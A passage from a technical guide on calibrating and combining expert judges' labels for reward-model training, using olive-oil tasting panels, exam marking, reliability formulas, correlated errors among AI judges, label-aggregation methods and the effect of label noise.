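coefficient = 100 × (1.25 × interquartile range) / (1.35 × √number of tasters × median)

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the scores. In one of the method's worked examples, eight tasters score an attribute 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.9, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.4. The median is 1.75 and the interquartile range is 0.70. The coefficient is 13.1%, which is below the 20% limit, so the result is accepted.

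If the coefficient exceeds 20%, the panel has to taste the oil again in another session. If this happens often, the leader should give the tasters extra training and check them individually. If an oil doesn't match its declared grade, the producer can ask for two more panels to test it, and the oil keeps the grade only if both confirm it.

The 20% limit is less strict than it sounds because the formula divides by the square root of the number of tasters, so it measures uncertainty in the median rather than disagreement among individuals. With a median of 1.75, a panel of eight passes with an interquartile range of up to 1.07, and a panel of 12 passes with up to 1.31. The median and quartiles also ignore extreme scores. If the taster who gave 2.4 had given 9, the coefficient would still be 13.1%.

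Three tasters out of eight could notice a strong defect without affecting the grade, because the median would still be 0. That may be acceptable for a flavour that most trained tasters should notice, but it would be dangerous when grading AI answers, where a cardiologist may be the only panellist to spot a harmful combination of drugs.

Under the method, a panel leader who finds an anomaly in a taster's score sheet should also invite the taster to revise it. This can correct a recording mistake, but it can also make an honest disagreement look like agreement.

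### Catching drift

Trained judges do not stay calibrated forever. ISO 11132 defines panel drift as a change over time in where a panel places an unchanging reference product on the scale. The International Olive Council's *Internal quality control guidelines for sensory analysis laboratories* (2026) suggest two kinds of check, neither compulsory. The first is a hidden duplicate for at least every 11 samples, or about 9% of the work. After 6 to 10 duplicates, the leader calculates two numbers for each taster:

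precision number = average of (first score − second score)²

deviation number = average of (taster's score − panel's median)²

Each should be no more than 2.0. A taster whose two scores always differ by 1.4 points has a precision number of 1.96 and just passes. The International Olive Council uses 0.7 points as the standard deviation of its method. If a taster's random error is that size, a test with six duplicates will wrongly fail them about 6% of the time, while a taster with twice that error will pass about 20% of the time. With ten duplicates, those figures fall to about 3% and 12%.

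The guidelines treat a failure on either number as poor performance, but a developer collecting expert labels should treat the two differently. A physician with a low precision number and a high deviation number has a steady opinion that the rest of the panel does not share. That physician may be wrong, belong to another school of thought, or be the only one who is right.

Neither number can detect a drift that the whole panel shares. If every taster gradually starts scoring a point higher, the median rises too, and duplicates tasted on the same day still match. The guidelines therefore also recommend tasting at least one reference oil each month. If necessary, this can be an oil whose values the laboratory has established by comparison with at least three accredited panels. The leader subtracts the reference value from the taster's or panel's score and divides the difference by 0.7. A result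 beyond ±2 is a warning, and one beyond ±3 requires more training.

Even this check misses modest drift. A panel that scores a point too high gets a result of 1.4, which triggers no warning, yet it would score an oil with a defect of 3.0 at 4.0 and downgrade it from virgin to ordinary virgin. The draft of ISO 11132 included an example of a cusum chart, a better tool that keeps a running total of deviations. If a panel scores every monthly reference half a point too high, the total reaches 6 points after a year, whereas random errors with a standard deviation of 0.7 would rarely take it past 5. ISO removed the annex containing this example from the final version, along with other material on comparing panels with each other and over time.

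Olive-oil panels have other sources of outside comparison. AOCS, a society of oil chemists, sends participating panels four oils every quarter. In September 2025, more than 120 panel leaders from 33 countries joined an online workshop in which each panel assessed over 28 oils, according to Olive Oil World Congress' *IOC reinforces global olive oil standards* (2025).

A taster who fails in a single session repeats the test, and needs retraining only after failing again. A taster whose cumulative results are outside the limits goes straight to retraining, and one who has been away for more than six months has to be checked before rejoining the panel. Tasters who need retraining stay off the panel until their results recover.

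### How much training helps

These procedures are much more detailed than the evidence that they work. Orden, Fernández-Fernández and colleagues (2018), in *Testing SensoGraph, a geometric approach for fast sensory evaluation*, asked 12 oenology students to arrange eight wines on a sheet of paper so that similar wines were close together. A statistical method then combined the 12 arrangements into one map. The map accounted for 54.5% of the variation in the first session and 61.5% when the students repeated the task. A panel trained under ISO 8586 reached 66.5%, but with different wines. The students' gain could be due to practice, familiarity with the same eight wines, or chance, so these results are weak evidence for training.

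Exam marking offers better evidence. Exam boards train markers on anchor scripts, which are real answers with agreed marks and explanations, and often slip scripts with known marks into a marker's queue to catch drift. *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (Beckman, Burke and colleagues, 2024) followed four undergraduates who marked written statistics answers as 0, 1 or 2. On the first day they had only a model solution and spoken advice from the instructor. During the week they attended a webinar, wrote their own marking guides and discussed their marks. On the fifth day they marked new answers with a detailed rubric that the instructor had helped develop for an earlier study. Ten weeks later they marked the same answers again.

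The first three columns show weighted kappa with the instructor, and the fourth shows each student's weighted kappa with their own earlier marks. The last column shows the highest agreement with the instructor that random error would allow. It is the square root of the product of the student's consistency and the instructor's consistency (0.82).

| Student | Day 1 | Day 5 | Week 10 | Consistency over ten weeks | Highest possible agreement |
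|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| F | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| G | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| H | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Three students improved by about 0.1 in the first week and kept the gain. Student H, the most experienced of the four, did not improve, perhaps because H already understood the subject much as the instructor did. By the end, F and G agreed with the instructor about as closely as their own consistency allowed. Their remaining disagreement was mostly occasion noise, so more discussion of the standard would help them little. The figures are uncertain by about 0.1 either way, and with only four students some of the pattern may be chance.

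The detailed rubric was introduced at the same time as the training, so either could have caused the improvement. Beckman and colleagues also acknowledge that the students may have become more like-minded after working together all summer. And the students were learning to agree with the instructor, who had written the questions, so closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean they marked more accurately.

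Individual students' standards shifted even as agreement improved. On one question, the students who gave the lowest and highest average marks on the first day had swapped places by the fifth. They may have overcorrected. The instructor could have caught this by comparing average marks on scripts with agreed scores.

A judge's standard does not have to drift, and a detailed rubric may help keep it stable for a long time. Beckman and colleagues report that an experienced grader in an earlier study rescored answers after about seven years, using the same rubric, and reached a weighted kappa of 0.88 with the original scores. This result comes from only one person using a three-point scale, and nobody measured the grader's consistency without the rubric.

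The psychiatrists still agreed poorly after calibration, while Spring Health's clinicians, who had a detailed form as well as calibration, agreed better. This suggests that training helps most when judges have something specific to learn.

### Reference pairs for AI answers

A reference pair, two AI answers with an agreed verdict and a written explanation, is the closest equivalent to a reference oil. Judges learn more from "Answer A is better because B tells a patient on warfarin to take ibuprofen" than from "A is better". Several specialists should judge each pair independently before it becomes a reference, as several panels do to establish a reference oil's values. The set should include easy pairs, close pairs and pairs in which both answers are bad.

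A developer can also make reference answers by inserting a known fault into a sound answer. Because the developer knows which version is right, these references test how well each physician can tell the two apart. The fault can vary in strength, like the rancidity in the 12 glasses of oil. A dose could be ten times the correct amount, double it or 10% above it, and the developer can see at what point each physician stops noticing the error.

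Experts should label new practice pairs alone and submit their verdicts before discussing them, as olive-oil tasters do, because discussion in the grant-panel experiments increased agreement within each panel but not between panels. They should then use the discussion to find out why their verdicts differed. If one expert missed a fact, the group can add the pair to its references.

Nobody can make a reference for helpfulness the way a laboratory makes one for rancidity, by adding a measured amount of rancid oil to a sample. The same explanation of a biopsy result may help a nurse and frighten a patient. A reference pair for helpfulness can show only what one group preferred for a particular reader, so whoever writes the explanation for the pair should state who was in the group and which reader they had in mind.

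Readers remember distinctive answers, so a project also needs a large stock of hidden references and should retire each one after a few uses. The correct verdict on a reference can become outdated when medical guidelines change, and references from older models can become too easy as models improve.

### Control limits and when to pause a judge

During paid work, the developer can hide reference pairs, or anchors, in each expert's queue. At fifteen minutes per comparison, ten anchors a week take about 6% of a full-time job and cost $1,000 per expert. The developer also needs a control limit, a score so low that chance is unlikely to explain it.

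Suppose an expert normally matches the agreed verdict on 90% of anchors, and the developer wants to know if that falls to 70%.

| Rule for flagging an expert | Steady expert wrongly flagged | Expert who has fallen to 70% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer right out of 10 | 1.3% | 35% |
| 7 or fewer right out of 10 | 7% | 62% |
| 7 or fewer out of 10, then again on ten new anchors | 0.5% | 38% |
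| 31 or fewer right out of 40, over four weeks | 1.5% | 89% |

A single week's result is a poor basis for removing anyone, because on a panel of 20 the second rule would wrongly flag one or two people every week. Combining four weeks is far more accurate but slower, so it makes sense to use both. If an expert scores seven or fewer in a week, the developer can give them ten extra anchors and talk with them. If the expert fails over four weeks, or fails again on the extra anchors, the developer can pause their work and should then check a sample of their labels since the last good result. The expert can return after passing on anchors they have not seen.

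An expert who misses an anchor should have the chance to defend the verdict before any retraining. If several experts miss the same anchor, it may be wrong or out of date. The developer should also track the panel's combined score, because a small decline shared across the panel will not show up in individual results. With 20 experts judging ten different anchors each, chance alone would usually move the weekly combined score no more than about 4 points from 90%, so a fall to 85% would probably be noticeable.

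These limits suit only anchors about facts or the developer's own rules. If applied to anchors on contested professional opinion, they would gradually remove everyone who disagrees with the anchors' answers, as entry tests would.

### Learning the same wrong rule

The main danger of training is that it can teach judges a shared convention, which raises agreement without making their judgments more valid. Suppose three physicians each identify the medically better answer 80% of the time, with independent errors. Their trainer then teaches them to prefer whichever answer tells the patient to see a doctor. This rule picks the better answer in only 70% of pairs, but the physicians now follow it 95% of the time.

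The last row of the table adds a second panel whose trainer taught a different rule. This rule is also right 70% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first rule.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One physician picks the better answer | 80% | 68% |
| The majority of three picks the better answer | 90% | 70% |
| Two physicians on the same panel agree | 68% | 90.5% |
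| The majorities of two separate panels agree | 81% | 58% |

The training would appear to have worked on every routine check. The physicians would agree with each other more, repeat their own verdicts more often, and do well on any anchor items whose answer key the trainer wrote. But a reward model trained on their labels would learn to recommend seeing a doctor whether or not the patient needs one.

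A panel of tasters can pass some of the published checks and still be wrong. In the 2020 draft of ISO 11132, "validation" could mean showing that a panel's results correlate with outside data, such as laboratory measurements, consumers' perceptions or other panels' results. The 2021 version dropped that part of the definition, so a panel passes validation by meeting set performance criteria. The International Olive Council points out that duplicates measure only random error and cannot show whether a panel classified an oil correctly.

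A second panel can expose the problem if a different leader trains it with separately written examples. Close agreement within each panel but poor agreement between them, as in the last two rows, suggests that each has learned its own convention. The test fails if both leaders teach the same rule. Olive-oil panels share reference values and attend the same workshops, so agreement between them shows that they apply the official method the same way. A grading system needs that consistency, but it is little evidence of whether the method captures what makes an oil good.

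Only an outside check can reveal a mistake that every panel has learned. For medical answers, a pharmacist could compare doses and interactions against official sources, or patients could read an answer and then explain what they would do next. For code, the developer can run tests. Each check covers only part of what makes an answer good, so the developer needs several.

The developer should start the comparison before training the experts. If a physician judges 200 pairs with a known better answer before training and 200 afterwards, a statistical test would detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 68% about four times out of five. Better still, the developer can train a randomly chosen half of the experts first and give both halves the same pairs. If the trained half agree more with each other but do no better on the outside criterion, the developer should rewrite the training before giving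 it to the rest.

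## Choosing the number of judges and combining their labels

Training can bring judges closer to a common standard, but each will still make random mistakes. If several people judge the same pair, combining their labels cancels out some of those mistakes. How much this helps depends on how closely the judges agree and, even more, on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### The Spearman–Brown formula

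Suppose real differences between items have variance V, and each judge's score also contains an independent error with variance E. The reliability of one judge's score is r = V / (V + E). Averaging the scores of k judges leaves V unchanged and divides the error variance by k, so the reliability of the average is V / (V + E/k). Multiplying the top and bottom by k, dividing both by V + E, and substituting r gives

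R = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

The psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown each published this formula in 1910. R estimates how closely the panel's average would correlate with that of a second panel of the same size. The table applies the formula to judges from earlier sections and uses the conventional target of 0.8.

| Judgment | One judge | Three judges | Five judges | Ten judges | Judges needed for 0.8 |
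|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists on boundaries | 0.087 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 42 |
| Psychiatrists on active listening | 0.295 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 10 |
| Reviewers of journal manuscripts | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 8 |
| Meteorologists | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 2 |

Most of the benefit of adding judges comes from the first few. With a formula result of 42 psychiatrists, rewriting the scale is much cheaper than recruiting that many.

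Tasting data fit the formula fairly well. Lawless and colleagues (1997), in *Evaluation of Wine Quality Using a Small-Panel Hedonic Scaling Method*, tested several panels on 14 Sauvignon Blancs. Six tasters had an average individual reliability of 0.53, and their panel's mean score had a reliability of 0.90 when they tasted again. The formula predicts 0.87, and with only 14 wines the difference could easily be chance. But tasters' personal habits also repeat when they taste again, so a different panel might agree with these six less than 0.90 suggests. Predicting agreement between panels requires an r calculated by comparing different judges.

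Averaging also helps untrained people. *TASTEBENCH* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) analysed consumers' ratings of how closely 215 plant-based foods resembled the animal products they imitate. Agreement was very low (alpha = 0.077). The median consumer put two foods in the same order as the other consumers' average 65.0% of the time. Panels of three did so 68.5% of the time and panels of five 72.5%. Noise in the averages limits the achievable figure to an estimated 82.5%. The gain from three people is uncertain (95% confidence interval 64.0% to 72.5%), but five were clearly better than one. These percentages measure agreement with other consumers, since no other standard exists for how much a vegan burger resembles beef.

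### What agreement implies about accuracy

For two-way choices, a developer can estimate accuracy from agreement by making some strong assumptions. Suppose one answer in each pair really is better, every judge picks it with the same probability p, and their errors are independent. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

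If agreement is 71%, as in GDPval, the probability p that a judge is right is (1 + √0.42) / 2, or 82%. (The equation for p has a second solution, in which judges are usually wrong.) A majority of three is right when at least two judges are, with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or 92%. A majority of five is right 96% of the time.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Even if judges do better than chance, the benefit of a majority depends on why they disagree:

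| What lies behind 71% agreement | One judge is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of nine is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair is equally hard | 82% | 92% | 99% |
| 42% of pairs are obvious and judges guess on the rest | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| On one pair in five, each judge has an 80% chance of being wrong | 70% | 76% | 80% |

In the second row, extra judges add nothing because nobody can tell the answers apart. In the third, some answers mislead most judges, perhaps because the answers are fluent and contain an error that only a subspecialist would notice. A larger panel then becomes more certain of the wrong verdict on those pairs. The developer can't tell which row applies from the agreement figure alone, so they need some pairs for which the better answer is known.

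### When judges share mistakes

The third row is a case of correlated errors. If n judges' errors each have variance E and any two of them correlate at ρ, the error in the average has variance E × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. This is the variance that a smaller number of independent judges would produce:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, five judges are worth 2.8 independent ones, and no panel, however large, is worth more than 1/0.2, or five.

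The Spearman–Brown formula cannot reveal this loss when r comes only from the judges' own scores. If every physician on a panel favours confident prose, they all give confident answers higher scores. This shared preference raises r because the calculation counts it as a real difference between the answers.

When a developer adds AI judges to a panel because they cost much less than physicians, correlated errors matter most. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority verdict of 100 people as the right answer. On the first set of 1,000 questions, the models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less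 than one. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time. For human annotators, the effective number of independent judges was between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the dataset.

Better models do not necessarily make more independent mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, where the better answer in each pair is known. The models averaged 92% accuracy individually, and their majority vote was only slightly more accurate, at 93.3%. Their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Choosing leading models from different companies did not help much, because they shared errors about as much as three of Google's Gemini models did.

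A more varied panel provides more independent information but is not always more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker open ones, the effective number of judges rose to 3.8, yet the majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time. The leading models were less accurate on a second dataset, about safety, and there the mixed panel did better than any other combination they tested.

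AI panels can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, a panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it still outperformed every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding a new prompt for the same family. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models. Replacing at most two of them with weaker but less similar models raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

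On a mixed panel, AI judges that make the same errors can outvote the human judges. Suppose three physicians are each right 82% of the time and their errors are independent. Their majority is right 92% of the time. The developer then adds three AI judges that are also right 82% of the time but always agree with each other, and settles ties by a coin toss. Accuracy falls to 87%, because the AI judges win whenever at least one physician agrees with them. Counting the AI judges as a single vote would restore the 92%. If they were right 92% of the time, the mixed panel would reach 94% under either rule. Before giving AI judges votes, a developer should measure their accuracy and shared errors on response pairs with trusted labels.

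### Six ways to combine labels

| Method | Data it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | An odd number of labels per pair | Ignores how strongly each judge prefers an answer |
| Mean | Graded labels | Gives more influence to judges who use the ends of the scale |
| Median | Graded labels, preferably an odd number | Ignores how extreme the minority's labels are |
| Trimmed mean | Graded labels, at least five per pair | Drops the most extreme labels even when they are right |
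| Dawid–Skene | Several labels per pair and many per judge | Treats a widely shared error as the truth |
| Bradley–Terry with a term for each annotator | Many labels per judge, but only one per pair | Can treat a minority school as unreliable |

The simple methods can produce different winners. Suppose five physicians use NVIDIA's scale, on which negative numbers favour Response 1, and give −1, −1, −1, +3 and +3. Response 1 wins the majority vote, and the median is −1. But the mean is +0.6, which favours Response 2, as does the trimmed mean of +0.33 after dropping the highest and lowest labels. The mean gives the better result if the two physicians who gave +3 noticed a dangerous dose in Response 1, but the median is better if they give +3 whenever they prefer Response 2. The physicians' written reasons are the best way to tell which explanation is right.

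*Wine Stars & Bars* (Bodington, 2025) describes the same problem in wine competitions, most of which add or average judges' scores. A judge who spreads scores widely has more effect on the ranking than one who keeps them close together. A total also hides disagreement, because scores of 3, 3 and 3 have the same total as 1, 3 and 5. One remedy is to convert scores to ranks, but this discards how far apart the judge thought the wines were.

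Equal weights can also make the combined label noisier than the best judge's label alone. If one judge's errors have a variance of 4 and another's have a variance of 16, their plain average has an error variance of (4 + 16) / 4, or 5. Weighting each judge by 1/variance reduces it to 3.2. But the developer first has to estimate those variances, and a dozen blind repeats give only a rough estimate.

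#### Dawid–Skene

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates judges' accuracy and the right answers together. It estimates a confusion matrix for each judge, which is a table of how often the judge gives each label for each true answer. The calculation usually starts by using the majority verdicts to estimate every judge's matrix. It then uses the matrices to recalculate the probability that each possible answer is true, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

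Suppose the method has estimated that one physician is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time. The first prefers A and the other two prefer B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

so A has an 80% chance of being better, although it lost the vote.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies this approach to preference labels. It scores each annotator's reliability by averaging the correct-label rates in their confusion matrix, and excludes from training any pair that the model predicts is a tie. The paper argues that the method doesn't unfairly penalise annotators who happened to get ambiguous pairs. That is probably only partly true, because a confusion matrix has no term for how hard a particular pair is.

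The bigger problem is that judges can share the same errors. If three of five physicians have learned the same wrong rule, the method will tend to rate those three as accurate and the other two as inaccurate, and give the three even more weight. Kohli measured the gap between the AI panel's accuracy and the accuracy that nine independent judges of the same quality would achieve. Dawid–Skene and accuracy weighting closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the right answers.

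#### A term for each annotator

Dawid–Skene needs several labels on each pair. A reward model can replace some of that repetition, because it learns from other pairs which answer is probably better. *RE-PO* (2025) combines the model's prediction with an estimate of each annotator's reliability. Suppose the model gives A an 80% chance of being better, and an annotator who is right 70% of the time chooses B. The probability that the annotator is right is

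(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.37

The label then counts for less in training. The annotator's new reliability is the average of these probabilities over all their labels, and the calculation repeats.

Another option is to put the annotator into the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(annotator k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αk × (rA − rB)))

αk measures how closely annotator k's choices follow the shared scores. When two answers' scores differ by 2 points, an annotator with an α of 1 chooses the better answer 88% of the time, one with an α of 0.5 does so 73% of the time, and one with an α of 0 guesses at random. A negative α means the annotator usually prefers the lower-scoring answer.

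Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn these α values and the reward model together. Their method does not need two experts to label the same pair, but most of the experts must be reliable, because reversing the sign of every score and every α leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The data therefore fit equally well whether the majority is right or backwards. In simulations with a reliable majority, the method found the correct direction about 99% of the time.

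Hosseini and colleagues intended negative values of α for adversarial annotators, whose labels become useful once the model reverses them. Reversing labels would be risky with physicians. If a fifth of the panel belongs to a school that consistently prefers the less aggressive treatment, the model could give those physicians negative values on pairs about treatment and count each of their labels as evidence for the opposite view. A developer using this method for experts should set a minimum of zero for α and investigate anyone whose α reaches it.

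*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a mental health dataset labelled by clinicians, uses annotator terms more cautiously. Each question has only a handful of labels, and fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model to each question could overfit them, so the paper's model also uses each clinician's labels on other questions. This smooths the results while keeping differences between clinicians.

### Filtering by agreement

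Many developers discard outlying labels before combining the rest. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the three closest of up to five labels for each pair and excluded pairs where those three differed by more than 2 points. They reported a weighted kappa of 0.89 for the labels that remained.

This figure is flawed because it could be perfect even if the judges chose their labels by flipping coins. Any five flips include at least three that match, so a developer who keeps three matching flips from every five can report perfect agreement.

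Graded labels have nearly the same problem. NVIDIA's scale has three steps on each side and no middle, so any five labels include at least three on the same side, and these cannot differ by more than 2 points. The rule can therefore never reject a pair with five valid labels. If five people labelled every pair by rolling a die, the three closest labels would have a weighted kappa of about 0.89, the same as NVIDIA's figure. The developer would also see no rejected pairs, whereas with three labels per pair, many rejections would warn them of the problem.

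NVIDIA's labels are clearly not random. One reward model trained on them picked the better answer 82.4% of the time on RM-Bench, and another did so 73.7% of the time on JudgeBench. Both tests have known answers, so these results are evidence that the labels are useful, while the filtered kappa provides almost no evidence of that.

An earlier NVIDIA dataset gives a more detailed picture. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had at least three people rate each answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities, and added two more people if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. Weighted kappa rose twice, first after improvements to the process and then after a final filter:

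| Quality | Kappa at first | Rise after improvements | Rise after final filter | Kappa at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | +0.241 | +0.085 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | +0.243 | +0.078 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | +0.218 | +0.041 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | +0.123 | +0.011 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | +0.194 | +0.012 | 0.548 |

To improve the annotations, the team clarified the guidelines, kept the three closest ratings, had at least two people review every annotation, and removed annotators who often disagreed with others. It then dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points. Overall, the team and its contractor discarded about half of all annotations.

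The last increase seems to result from selection. Kappa rose by 0.085 for helpfulness, the quality used for filtering, and by nearly as much for correctness, which has a 0.94 correlation with helpfulness in these data. It rose by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. The earlier improvement is more convincing. Verbosity has almost no correlation with helpfulness, so keeping people who agreed about helpfulness would probably not have raised agreement about verbosity from 0.34 to 0.54. Clearer guidelines and the removal of careless annotators are more likely explanations.

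Filtering is defensible because some labels are plain mistakes, made when the annotator misread the question or clicked the wrong option. On an easy pair, such a label pushes the reward model hard in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues recognized that people can also differ for good reasons, and chose the 2-point limit as a compromise between removing noise and keeping data. A model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, while the same base model trained on the first HelpSteer dataset, which had one annotator per answer and no such filter, scored 66.1%. HelpSteer2 also had better answers and different questions, so filtering can explain only part of the improvement.

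The case for discarding labels that disagree with the majority is weaker when the judges are specialists, because a cardiologist who disagrees with four colleagues may be the only one who noticed a drug interaction. Developers can more safely discard labels for other reasons, such as a written justification that describes the wrong answer or a reversal that the judge admits was a slip. A developer that filters by agreement should also report kappa for the unfiltered labels and the share of labels it discarded.

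### When to keep individual labels

Developers should store each judge's label, because the verdict "A is better" doesn't show whether the vote was 5–0 or 3–2. They must also decide whether to train on the individual labels or on the verdict.

According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), reward models are normally trained on the majority vote. The paper tests treating each annotator's label as a separate training example instead. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score gap that best fits three labels for A and two for B is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. Training on a single majority label for A always pushes the gap wider, as though the vote had been unanimous. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes an approach that takes more computation, in which developers train a separate classifier on each annotator's labels and combine the predictions.

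A single combined label is enough when the question has a right answer that experts can determine from the evidence, or when they are applying the developer's rules. It is better to keep each judge's label when professionals hold different views, or when the question is about users' tastes. If 60% of cardiologists prefer one way of breaking bad news and 40% prefer another, a majority label records only the first preference.

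Estimating such a split takes far more people than reaching a verdict. A random panel of three would favor the less popular option 35% of the time. With 25 cardiologists, the estimated share would usually fall within about 19 percentage points of the true 60%, and with 100, within about 10. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) tested models trained on labels from 3 to 100 people per item. Li and colleagues note in their review of such work that the point at which more labels stop helping can depend on whether the goal is to predict the split on each item or to rank items by how much people disagree.

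Even a large number of comparisons may not reveal how experts' preferences are divided. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mix of preferences in a varied population. Suppose half of a profession ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In another profession, all six possible orders are equally common. If each expert compares only one pair, every pair splits 50–50 in both professions. Asking each expert to rank all three answers would reveal the difference, because nobody in the first profession ranks B first.

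### More judges or more pairs

With a fixed labeling budget, assigning more judges to each pair means labeling fewer pairs. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) illustrates this tradeoff with a budget of 12,000 labels, which can cover 12,000 examples once or 4,000 examples three times with a majority vote.

A rough measure of the information in a two-way label that is right with probability p is (2p − 1)², which is 1 for a label that is always right and 0 for a coin toss. If each judge is right 82% of the time, with independent errors, this measure is 0.42 for a single label and 0.70 for a majority of three. The 12,000 single labels then carry as much information as about 5,000 perfect ones, and the 4,000 majority verdicts as much as about 2,800. Labeling 12,000 items once is therefore much more informative than labeling 4,000 items three times, although more of the single labels are wrong.

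This assumes that new pairs are free. But in specialist work, someone may spend hours writing a realistic question and assembling the files. With the other assumptions unchanged, three judges per pair become the better choice once preparing a pair costs more than about two labels, or $200 if a label costs $100.

Experiments also support spreading labels over more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicted how panels of annotators would label items, mostly in datasets about emotion. Spreading a fixed budget over many items beat concentrating it on fewer in all 15 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. On a dataset of acted speech, the first extra label on an item reduced a measure of prediction error by 0.58, and the second by only another 0.22. According to the paper, these results may not apply to every project. A theoretical result by Dorner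 and Hardt, which Li and colleagues cite, also favours labelling more items over relabelling when the budget is large enough, under particular assumptions about two-way comparisons.

The developer could also spend the money on cheaper judges. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared labels costing $1 with less accurate ones costing $0.10, on five tasks with two possible answers. Buying only cheap labels worked best with $64 or less. A mixture worked best from $256 to just under $1,024, and above that level only expensive labels were worth buying. The dollar thresholds will differ for medical or legal answers, and cheap labels are not worth buying if untrained judges consistently prefer the wrong answer.

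Test pairs need more judges than training pairs because a wrong verdict in a test set counts against every model that gets the pair right. A reasonable plan is to buy one label for most training pairs, three for a random sample of training pairs, and five or more for each test pair. The labels on the random sample show how much experts disagree, and the developer should choose the sample before seeing any labels.

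A developer that wants a majority of three can ask two experts first and a third only if those two disagree. The verdict is the same as if all three had judged every pair. With 71% agreement, this takes an average of 2.29 labels per pair instead of 3, which lowers the average cost per verdict from $300 to $229. The developer should calculate agreement from the first two labels only, since the third expert sees only the pairs on which the first two disagreed.

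## Training and testing a reward model on imperfect labels

Some labels will be wrong, however carefully a developer chooses experts and combines their verdicts. Random mistakes and mistakes the experts share damage a reward model in different ways, and buying more labels helps only with the random ones.

### Random errors shrink the gaps between scores

Let P be the probability that experts would prefer answer A if nobody ever slipped, and let e be the share of labels that flip at random. A label for A is then either a real preference for A that did not flip or a preference for B that did, so

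observed preference for A = P × (1 − e) + (1 − P) × e = e + (1 − 2e) × P

The table uses an error rate of 18%, which 71% agreement would imply if every pair were equally hard. The score gaps are those that best fit the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Preference for A without errors | Preference for A with 18% of labels flipped | Score gap without errors | Score gap the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
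| 80% | 69% | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 95% | 79% | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| 99% | 81% | 4.6 | 1.5 |

A still wins in every row, as it would at any error rate below 50%, but the widest gaps shrink most. If experts reject a dangerous dose 99% of the time and an awkward paragraph 80% of the time, the reward model should deduct more than three times as many points for the dose as for the paragraph, but with these errors it deducts less than twice as many.

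When a choice is nearly even, an error rate of e multiplies the experts' measured lean towards one option by 1 − 2e, so the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to detect it. That is about 2.4 times as many at an error rate of 18%, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. At $100 a label, a question that 1,000 perfect labels would settle for $100,000 costs about $244,000 when 18% of labels are wrong.

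Label errors preserve a reward model's ranking of answers only if they are equally common on every kind of pair, which is unlikely. In *CQA-Eval*, physicians repeated nearly all their ratings of correctness but fewer than half of their ratings of how well an answer communicated the risks. For example, physicians might pick the better answer 80% of the time, whether the answers differ in coverage of risks or in clarity. If 30% of labels then flip on pairs that differ in coverage of risks, and 5% on pairs that differ in clarity, the reward model learns a gap of 0.5 points for coverage and 1.2 for clarity. It will then score a clear answer that omits the risks above a clumsy one that covers them, although the physicians value the two qualities equally.

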